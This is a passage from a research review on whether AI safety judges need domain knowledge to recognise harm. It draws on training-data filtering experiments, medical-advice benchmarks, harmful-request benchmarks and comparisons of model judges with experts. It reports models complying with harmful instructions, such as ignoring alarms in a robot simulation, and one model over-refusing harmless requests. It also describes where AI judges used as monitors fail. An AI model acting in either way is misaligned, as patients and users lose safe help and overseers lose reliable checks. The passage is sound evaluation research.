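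The classifiers that did the filtering give separate evidence that small models with little specialist training can recognise a topic. Rathi and Radford scored them by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of medical tokens caught. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each, trained on educational web pages, scored 0.880, while a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.812. Taking half of the small models' training text from biomedical papers instead made almost no difference: they scored 0.877, and on a second set of texts their score rose from 0.830 to 0.834. However, the small models learned from labels produced by much more capable models, and the web pages already contained some medicine.

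### Refusing medical questions

A probe shows what information a model's activations contain, but not how the model uses it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions with a single sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

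| Training text | New health questions | New ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The rate used for comparison | Answered normally |
| Medical tokens removed | Refused at twice that rate | No notable increase in refusals |
| Medical tokens masked | Refused slightly less often | Answered normally |
| Medical documents dropped | Refused only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Often refused |

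The model that had never seen a medical word learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model, which knew the most medicine. It refused about twice as many of the new health questions, so the unfiltered model can have refused at most about half of them, even after training to refuse them. The unfiltered model could answer both health questions and other questions, so the difference between the two may have been harder for it to learn.

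The model trained with document filtering performed worst, although it knew more medicine than the two trained with token filtering. Its training data excluded whole medical articles but kept medical sentences scattered through other documents, which left it with patchy knowledge closer to that of an ordinary weak model. This may be why it was so poor at separating requests it should refuse from ordinary ones, but Rathi and Radford did not test this. In a second version, where the models gave a fixed refusal signal instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests, so part of the problem may have been how it learned to phrase a refusal.

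None of these models had to judge whether anything was harmful. The health questions were ones that the public commonly searches for, and the correct behaviour was to refuse all of them.

### Telling one part of medicine from another

Rathi and Radford also tested whether probes fitted to their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, could sort medical research papers into neurology and infectious disease. The models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than the unfiltered model, and worse than the model trained with document filtering, which had kept more medicine. The same small models could tell either subject from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model.

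Rathi and Radford conclude that a developer could not give such a model separate rules for separate parts of the missing field. The model could learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would struggle to learn to refuse questions about neurology while answering questions about infections.

The coupling claim therefore contains two claims: that a model needs competence in a field to recognise that a text belongs to it, and that it needs competence to make distinctions within the field. The first is false for these models, since filtering reduced medical exam scores to chance but left topic recognition nearly intact. The evidence supports the second, since losing knowledge made the models worse at these distinctions, and the model that lost less knowledge lost less of the ability.

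The evidence for the claim about distinctions within a field is much weaker, because it comes from a single pair of subjects and only the smallest models. Filtering also hurt small models most on the task of spotting medical text, and larger ones caught up. The same might happen with neurology and infectious disease, but a test at one size can't show whether it does. The test also measured how well models sort papers by subject, rather than how well they judge harm. Sorting is probably easier than telling a correct dose from a fatal one, because papers on the brain and papers on infections use different words, whereas two prescriptions may differ in only one. A model that has trouble with the easier task will probably have trouble with the harder one, unless the tone or stated purpose of the text reveals the harm.

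As in the mushroom example, the score of a judge that recognises only the topic depends on what the harmless texts are about. Suppose a judge flags 95% of medical texts and 5% of all others, and all the harmful texts are medical. If none of the harmless texts are medical, its balanced accuracy is 95%. If half of them are medical, it passes only half of the harmless texts, and its balanced accuracy drops to 72.5%. If all of them are medical, its balanced accuracy is 50%.

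### Taking toxic language out of the training text

Earlier experiments removed toxic text, meaning text that is insulting, obscene, threatening or hateful, rather than a field of knowledge. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text with varying amounts of toxic material removed. A tool called the Perspective API scored each document from 0 to 1 for how toxic it was likely to be, and the researchers dropped every document above a chosen threshold. They also tried dropping the documents with the lowest scores instead.

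They then trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new examples from three collections. Each score below is the percentage chance that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The last two columns give the average percentage change, relative to the unfiltered model, in identifying toxic text and in writing it.

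| Documents dropped | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Identifying | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
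| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 |

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models worse at both generating and recognising it. Later training on labelled examples did not make up for the missing text. The two abilities therefore seem to be linked. The researchers advise developers who want a model to recognise toxic text to train it on more of it.

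However, the strictest filter halved toxic writing while lowering identification by only about 5%. Part of this difference comes from how the two abilities were measured. The tool that chose which documents to drop also scored the models' writing, so filtering was bound to do well on that measure, while the tests of identification used other definitions of toxicity. The loss in identification also looks larger when measured from 50, the score expected from guessing. On the fourth round of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech, the score fell from 34.2 points above guessing to 25.6, a loss of a quarter. On ToxiGen, which also concentrates on subtle cases, the score fell by less than a point.

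The smaller changes in the table may be noise. Longpre and colleagues trained one model for each setting, and their paper gives two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered web text. The two sets differ by up to 1.9 points on a single collection, although their averages nearly agree. The falls of 7 and 9 points on DynaHate under the strictest filter are much larger than that.

Filtering also leaves a model with less text to learn from, which could reduce any ability. Another set of experiments in the same paper makes this unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the kind of text removed seems to have mattered more than the amount. When the researchers dropped computer code and mathematics from a mixed collection called the Pile, 80.9% of the text remained and toxicity identification rose by 0.2%. When they instead dropped documents with toxicity scores above 0.5, 80.7% remained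 and toxicity identification fell by 1.6%.

### Adding toxic text back

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They mixed clean web text with posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, and raised the posts' share of the total to 25% in steps of five percentage points. At each step, they trained a model of about a billion parameters twice. They used the same amount of clean text every time.

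Detection of toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose. The researchers also fitted a probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled. When 25% of the training text was toxic, the probes were on average 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate. This gain is small, but the number of heads with highly accurate probes also rose. The models given more toxic text were also trained on up to 28% more text in total, which may account for some of the improvement.

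Li and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it stores them as directions that overlap. They define the *entanglement* of a feature as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other feature:

entanglement of feature *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 if a feature overlaps with no other and 1 if it coincides with another. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than √[(*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)]. The toy network had 12 features in 4 dimensions, which gives a minimum of 0.43, and its common features had an entanglement of around 0.8. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was higher, and it fell towards that of the others as the researchers added examples.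 If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little of it stores it in almost the same direction as something else, and any classifier that reads the model will confuse the two.

Better recognition also made the models easier to control, up to a point. The researchers shifted the activations of the 30 most useful heads away from the direction associated with toxicity as the model wrote. Without this steering, the model trained with 10% toxic text wrote more toxic continuations than the clean model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. With weak steering it scored 16.3, lower than the clean model's 19.8 under strong steering, and its general command of language suffered less. When the share of toxic text rose above 10%, steered toxicity increased again even though detection kept improving, so a change that improves recognition does not always improve behaviour.

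### Why medicine and toxicity gave different results

Removing medical text from the training data left a model almost as good at spotting medical text, but removing toxic text made a model worse at spotting toxic text. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks are different. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model trained without it can recognise medical text by the unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words, which the model has seen many times in harmless sentences, so it needs examples to learn which combinations are offensive.

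If that is right, harmful medical advice resembles toxic language in that ordinary words can become harmful in combination. "Daily" and "weekly" are ordinary words, but one of them can be dangerous when combined with a particular drug and disease. Success at spotting medical text would then be weak evidence of success at spotting bad medical advice, and the toxicity experiments would be better evidence.

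Experiments that filter toxic text from training data are not a very close match for a judge that lacks technical knowledge. People recognise an insult from a lifetime of social experience, and even heavily filtered web text is full of evidence about what offends people. A model can therefore fill in much of what the filter removed, but it cannot work out the correct interval between methotrexate doses from general reading in the same way. The modest fall in toxicity identification may therefore understate what a judge loses when it lacks the facts of a technical field.

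### Adding specialist knowledge and harmful examples

The experiments so far test whether a model needs knowledge to recognise harm. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results on whether knowledge is enough to make a model behave safely. They started with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with little or no safety training. They added several *experts*, which are small sets of additional weights, each trained on one kind of material. For each token, a separately trained *router* picks two experts at each layer and mixes their outputs.

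In the main version, each expert learned from harmful answers in one category, such as cybercrime. The router learned from only 800 safe, informative answers by GPT-4. The idea was that the harmful answers contain useful knowledge of the subject, and that the router can learn to use this knowledge without reproducing the harm.

To find out what the experts contributed, the researchers replaced them and kept the router's 800 training examples the same. They measured the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4o judged safe. GPT-4o also rated the safe answers for informativeness from 1 to 10.

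| What the experts learned from | Cybercrime | Drugs and weapons | Economic crime | Psychological harm | Informativeness (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts (Mistral-7B alone) | 9.2% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 20.5% | 5.4 |
| Specialist material | 10.2% | 19.5% | 9.2% | 23.7% | 2.0 |
| Harmful answers | 79.8% | 73.5% | 86.9% | 93.7% | 7.5 |
| Fixed refusals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 5.2 |
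| 8,000 safe answers | 86% | 84% | 89% | 93.9% | 8.2 |

The specialist experts had learned from medical, cybersecurity, finance and mental health data. With them, the share of safe answers stayed about the same as in Mistral-7B, and the few safe answers became less informative. So more training in a field did not make the model safer in that field, which fits reports that models tuned for a specialist field can behave less safely than the general models they came from. The refusal experts were safe nearly every time although they had learned nothing about any field, so refusing did not require competence, as was also true of the models that had never read any medicine.

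Hashemzadeh and colleagues warn against concluding from this comparison that knowledge of harmful material matters and knowledge of the field does not. They describe the comparison as illustrative, and their specialist material did not cover the same subjects as the harm categories. The harmful answers also came from the same collection as the test questions, so the experts trained on them had practised replying to this kind of request, while the specialist experts had not. An expert trained on accurate, harmless answers about drugs and weapons might have done much better.

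Another result from the same study is more informative about transfer. The version with four harmful-answer experts had no expert and no safe examples for the other fifteen categories in the test, yet between 76.5% and 96% of its answers in those categories were safe, compared with between 11.1% and 27.1% of Mistral-7B's answers to the same requests. What the router learned about answering safely carried over to subjects it had not been trained on. But the router could rely on what Mistral-7B already knew about those subjects, so this does not show that a model ignorant of them would do as well.

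The experiment also never asked a model to judge whether an answer was safe. The router chooses experts that lead to a safe answer, and it can do this even if the system can't tell whether someone else's answer is safe. A safe answer can also leave out the difficult part of the question. A model asked how to dump industrial waste in a river can explain the damage and the law without knowing which chemicals would go undetected, but a judge reading another model's instructions might need to know that.

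### Filtering dangerous knowledge itself

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied dangerous knowledge directly rather than using medicine as a stand-in. They filtered material related to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Rathi and Radford, the filtered models were about ten times more resistant to being retrained on the missing knowledge than models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Both results concern what the models can be made to do, and leave open whether they could still recognise a dangerous request, or tell a dangerous protocol from a harmless one in the same area of biology.

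The model's ability to use removed knowledge when the prompt supplies it is a problem for a developer who wants the model to stay ignorant, but it would help a judge, which might be able to fill the gap in its knowledge from a reference text.

Existing methods would allow a direct test. A researcher could train one model with medical text and one without it, train both as judges on the same labelled medical answers, and give them new answers in pairs. In some pairs, the harmful version would differ from the harmless one only in a medical fact. In others, it would differ in the user's stated purpose. If the coupling argument is right, the model without medical training would fail on the factual pairs and do about as well as the other model on the purpose pairs. Repeating the test with a drug reference in the prompt would show how much of the lost accuracy the reference can restore.

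Small models may be too weak for this comparison. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on medical questions for filtering to make a measurable difference, and that even the 1.8-billion-parameter models needed educational text to do reasonably well. At that scale both judges might fail on the factual pairs, the filtered one because it had never read any medicine and the unfiltered one because it had not learned enough. The comparison would need a model large enough to learn the field from unfiltered text, and the researcher would have to pay to train it twice, once with the filter and once without.

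## Comparisons across models

Comparing models that developers have already released is cheaper than running a training experiment, but the results are harder to interpret. Hundreds of these models exist, and they differ in how much they know. Researchers can test many of them for both competence and safety, and see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. However, the models also differ in size, age and safety training, any of which could affect the results.

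### The correlation method

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used this method to examine safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare the safety of their models. They suspected that many of these tests mostly measure general ability, which would let a developer present a more capable model as a safer one.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability, from school mathematics to medical exam questions. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread, then looked for the weighted sum of the twelve scores on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This sum is a model's *capabilities score*, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For each safety benchmark they then calculated:

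capabilities correlation = the rank correlation, across models, between the capabilities score and the safety score

A rank correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. A negative value would mean that more capable models tend to be less safe.

Developers use Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench to test alignment with human preferences. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a capabilities correlation of 0.62. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by language models, had one of 0.79. Tests of ability correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average, so Ren and colleagues conclude that the two alignment tests largely measure ability too.

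The method does not show why two measures correlate. The computation used to train a model correlated with the two benchmarks about as strongly as ability did (0.62 and 0.80). Developers who can afford more computation can probably also afford more safety training, so capability and safety may rise together even if neither causes the other.

### Medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a test of how safe language models' medical advice is. The researchers took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three doctors rated the benefit and harm of each action. A model loses points for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out necessary ones. Its score on each case starts at 1 and falls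 towards 0 according to the severity of its errors, and a single severe error is enough to bring it to 0. The model's safety score is its average over all cases.

The version from December 2025 covered 31 models. Their safety scores correlated at 0.61 with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and at 0.64 with their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in safety scores that each measure accounts for, which is 37% for GPQA-Diamond and 41% for LMArena. The estimates are imprecise. Even if all 31 models had a GPQA-Diamond score, the 95% confidence interval around 0.61 would run from about 0.33 to 0.79, or from 11% to 63% of the variance.

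Wu and colleagues conclude that common measures of a model's intelligence do not reliably predict its safety. But the correlations they found are high by the standard of *Safetywashing*, nearly as large as those between two tests of ability. (The comparison is rough because the two studies used different kinds of correlation.) I think both descriptions are fair. More capable models did tend to give safer advice, but a hospital choosing between two models of similar ability would learn little from their GPQA scores about which was safer.

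Safety had no significant link with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. This result bears most directly on coupling, because if competence in a field produced safety in it, MedQA should predict safe medical advice better than a general science test does. But MedQA had probably become too easy to be informative. Wu and colleagues point out that language models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, and when most models get nearly everything right, the scores cannot be used to tell which has more medical knowledge. Size, release date and the ability to reason at length before answering did not predict safety either, although they sorted the models into only three size classes, the largest of which started at 100 billion parameters.

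Models differed in safety partly because some recommend tests and treatments more readily than others. Wu and colleagues measured *restraint*, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value. Models with moderate restraint were the safest, because very restrained models left out necessary tests and treatments. A prompt that made GPT-5, a restrained model, recommend more improved its safety, while a similar prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less restrained model, less safe. Such prompts add no medical knowledge, so two models with the same medical knowledge could get quite different safety scores.

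In 2026 Wu and colleagues published a larger version, with ten altered variants of each case and results for 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. They focused on 20 of the models and the four tools. The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, which suggests that access to medical sources makes advice safer, although their makers also designed them for this kind of question.

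More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and this share was larger for systems that performed worse. An answer can leave out an urgent test even when every sentence in it is correct. To catch that, a judge has to know what a good answer would have contained, which is close to being able to write one. The coupling argument is therefore probably stronger for omissions than for errors such as a wrong dose, where knowing a single fact can be enough to catch the mistake.

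### Radiology questions with and without the facts

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that safety does not follow accuracy. An earlier version was titled *Safety and accuracy follow different scaling laws in clinical large language models*. They tested 34 models, ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a *high-risk error*. Each model answered every question under six conditions. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

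| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The explanation and a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
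| As many passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

These figures show less divergence than the title suggests. High-risk errors are a subset of wrong answers, so they tend to fall as accuracy rises. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk stayed between 40% and 47% throughout. The clearest divergence came with the step from a single search to a multi-step search, when accuracy rose by 2.1 points but high-risk errors also rose by 0.7 points. Dangerous wrong answers that a model gave consistently when asked the same question repeatedly rose from 5.7% to 8.0%.

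Wind and colleagues also found that the condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family (Llama or Qwen, for example) accounted for only 9% and 8%. But a family can contain both very small and very large models, and differences within a family count as unexplained variation (42% for accuracy and 43% for high-risk errors), so these figures do not show that size matters little. The researchers call their analysis of model size descriptive because the models also differ in training data, design and safety training.

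The effect of the clinician's explanations is more informative about coupling. Average accuracy varied by about 18 points across model families without the explanations, but every family scored between 90.4% and 97.0% with them, and the weakest families gained the most. The specific checklists in the study by Farrow and colleagues had a similar effect on judges. The clinician knew the correct answers and wrote the explanations to support them, so the result is an upper limit on how much reference material can help. The searches, which were not tailored to the answers, raised accuracy by less than five points.

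The models also made many of the same mistakes. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when they had only the question. Another of these models, acting as judge, would probably have approved many of those answers. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three and took a majority vote, all three members chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of the questions. A model's confidence, measured by how consistently it repeated its answer, was also a weak warning of error. It averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

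### Requests to do harm

The two medical studies concern advice harm, so their safety tests necessarily partly measure competence. By contrast, a model can do well on a test of misuse harm simply by refusing.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% across models.

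Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the larger and newer ones were safer. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression to 45 of them to separate the effects of size and release date. The violation rate was 10.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale), and 13 points lower for each standard deviation later in release date. The median violation rate was 72.8% for open models and 23.7% for proprietary ones, a larger difference than either of these.

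Medical training made no clear difference. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models with extra medical training to their general-purpose counterparts, and seven of the medical models violated the principles less often. The average difference was 3.4 points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.451). Results varied by developer. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe.

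This is only weak evidence against coupling, because recognising the harm in most of the instructions takes no medical knowledge. Anyone can see that a robot should not push a patient out of bed. Models had more trouble with instructions that sounded reasonable, especially ones about medical devices and emergencies. One told the robot to turn up the oxygen on a life-support machine, which sounds helpful, but nobody had authorised the change.

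In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 harmful requests that require specialist knowledge to understand. They collected terms for hazardous substances and concepts from official regulations in six fields: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They then looked up less familiar names for the same things in scientific databases and built the requests around them. A model that knows a substance only by its common name may therefore fail to notice the danger. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of the requests and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%, though both models are now old.

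Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that open models specialised in a scientific field were "markedly underaligned". Larger models and longer reasoning produced fewer harmful responses, but the improvement levelled off. A model that answers a harmful request in accurate detail has evidently understood the technical terms, so ignorance does not explain why it didn't refuse. These results, the robot study and the tests of specialist experts by Hashemzadeh and colleagues are fairly good evidence that a model can be competent in a field and still behave unsafely in it.

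A model that knows too little chemistry to give a dangerous answer can look safe on this test even if it never noticed the danger, so a weak model's safe result is not evidence that recognising harm requires no competence in the field. The selection of requests also complicates comparisons by size. Jiang and colleagues kept only requests that could draw a harmful response from at least one of three small models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. This removed requests that all three refused or could not answer, so the test probably makes models of that size look less safe than a random sample of requests would.

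### Recognising harm and acting on it

All these comparisons measure a model's own behaviour. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then act on it, so a model that complies may have failed at either step. A model used as a judge only has to recognise the harm.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) present evidence that many failures occur at the second step. They gave each of nine models 1,357 harmful texts and paired every text with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising it. Overall, the models responded harmfully to 51% of the translation requests. GPT-5.2 responded harmfully to an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks per text, compared with 1.9 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was the safest, at 0.2.

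Chu and colleagues then asked models to translate 94 hateful texts, using three different prompts. One gave only the task, another told the model to skip any safety check, and the third told it to check the text for safety first. People labelled the responses by hand. The instruction to check first substantially reduced the number of harmful responses. It contained no information about the texts, so the models must already have been able to recognise much of the harmful material they would otherwise have translated. An extra instruction had a similar effect in Xu's experiment on leaked customer details.

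The test leaves some doubt about how well the models recognised harm, because all 94 texts were hateful. A model that responded to the instruction by refusing every text would have got a perfect result. Nakao and Takemoto saw one model come close to this when they gave the 17 models with the highest violation rates a general reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%, while the average violation rate across the 17 models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Chu and colleagues would have needed harmless texts about the same groups of people to tell better recognition from greater caution.

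Developers may also reasonably disagree about whether a model should translate hateful text, since historians and content moderators need such translations. A model that translates the text may therefore recognise that it is hateful but follow a different policy. Recognising hateful language also requires little specialist knowledge, so the result does not show that a model would recognise a dangerous chemistry protocol if told to check it.

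A model can recognise harm and still act harmfully, so ranking models by how safely they behave is a poor guide to which would be good judges. The rankings also change from one test of behaviour to another. The Llama 3 model that was safest with harmful texts belongs to the family with the worst record in the robot study, where all 17 Llama models had violation rates above 60%. Differences in safety training and in the form of the task could produce such a reversal even if the models can recognise the same harms.

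Advice harm is different because a model must produce the right answer to avoid it, whereas a judge may be able to recognise an answer that it could not have produced. The 2026 version of NOHARM includes a relevant trial, although its reviewers were people. Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist doctors to write plans for some of the cases, and let them consult GPT-5.4 for part of the work. The doctors did better with the model, but they often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested, and still scored lower than many of the models did alone. Adding all of the model's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced better results than either achieved separately. The doctors may have failed to see the value of the suggestions, or may have seen it but not written them down.

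Wu and colleagues also had one model revise another's advice. Revision by a different model worked 2.6 points better than self-revision on their combined measure of harmful recommendations and omissions, but which model made the final revision mattered more. This may be because better advisers are also better at finding mistakes, but a reviser can also improve an answer by replacing it with its own, without noticing what was wrong with the original. All the revisers were strong models, so the experiment cannot show how a weak one would do. Studies that compare judges' verdicts with those of clinicians measure the ability to find mistakes more directly.

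## Judges compared with experts

Researchers can test a judge directly by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same answers, or by planting errors in correct work and counting how many the judge finds. Most studies that do this concern harm from advice.

### Marking an exam without the answer key

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether a model can mark answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. They took 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench and worked with specialists to write 160 harder ones on business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts with degrees in finance marked each answer, using an expert's answer as a reference, and counted it as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no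 clear verdict.

Five of the models also acted as judges. In one version of the test, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It did this with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person. The table shows each judge's agreement with the analysts as kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Results are separate for questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

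| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
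| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer (kappa 0.78) and about 65% of the time on questions it had got wrong (kappa 0.30). These percentages assume that the correct answer comes first as often as second. Every judge did worse on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them.

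The drop alone is weak evidence, because a question that is hard to answer may be hard to mark for other reasons, such as a long calculation. The human-written references are better evidence, because they change the information the judge has but not the question. With them, GPT-4o's score on the questions it had failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83, close to its 0.92 on the others. Most of its difficulty therefore came from lacking the right answer, as expected from the coupling argument. This problem may not be visible in a judge's overall score. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so most of its verdicts were on questions it could answer.

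Writing its own reference answer first gives a judge no new knowledge, yet it raised Phi 4's score from 0.67 to 0.88 on the questions it could answer. Without that step, Phi 4 was not using knowledge it had, which is the kind of shortfall that Xu calls utilisation. On questions a judge had answered incorrectly, its own reference usually lowered its score, because it was comparing other models' answers with its own mistake. Yi 1.5 is the clearest case of unused knowledge. Without a reference, it scored only 0.31 on questions it had answered correctly, so being able to answer a question is not enough to mark other models' answers well.

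A weak judge with good reference answers can outperform a strong judge without them. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, agreed with people more when given high-quality references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. As the table shows, the advantage came from questions the judge itself had failed, where agreement was 0.63 for Qwen with a human reference and 0.16 for GPT-4o with its own. GPT-4o was ahead on questions the judge could answer, by 0.86 to 0.78. The two judges failed different questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

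The reference must be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Human-written references lost much of their advantage when the researchers compared them with GPT-4o answers that people had checked. Slightly wrong references could be worse than none, because they led the judges to mark correct answers as incorrect. Of the 40 model-written reference answers in MT-Bench that the researchers checked, 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

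These results concern correctness, and many wrong answers about lease accounting would hurt nobody. The questions also need calculation as well as knowledge, and all the models are now old. The result is hard to apply to safety mainly because a reference answers the whole question, which leaves the judge little to do except compare two texts. Chatbot users ask new questions, and nobody has written the answers in advance. Krumdick and colleagues expect a weaker judge to become less informative as the gap between it and the model it marks grows. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in the same situation, a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

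### When the experts disagree too

Unlike finance questions of this kind, questions about diet or anxiety usually have no single right answer, and specialists often prefer different answers. Szymanski and colleagues had dietitians and psychologists choose between two answers to questions in their fields, and compared their choices with a GPT-4 judge's. The judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, these figures rose to 68% and 64%.

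The dietitians agreed with each other only 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, so the judge's percentages are better than they look. Choosing at random would give about 50% agreement. The dietitians beat that by 25 points, and the judge in its expert role beat it by 18. In psychology, the margins were 22 points for the psychologists and 14 for the judge. In both fields, a general model given no extra facts achieved more than half of the specialists' improvement over chance.

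A judge can often agree with a dietitian about which of two answers is better without noticing that the worse one is dangerous, because the answers may differ in tone, length and clarity as well as in accuracy. Szymanski and colleagues found that the judge often overlooked harmful or inaccurate advice that the specialists noticed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar result in law. Three models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored between 70 and 74 points in the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90% from a competent candidate. When another language model marked their work, its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee of judges and chamber members. The committee was assessing legal interpretation, where a fluent argument can rest on a misreading of the statute.

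### Planting errors in medical records

When experts disagree, it is hard to tell a judge's mistake from a difference of opinion. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from work known to be correct and adding one error at a time. The work came from *agents*, language models that act through other software, in this case a simulated hospital records system with data on 100 patients. A task might require the agent to look up a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it is low. A *trajectory* consists of the agent's requests, the system's responses and the final answer.

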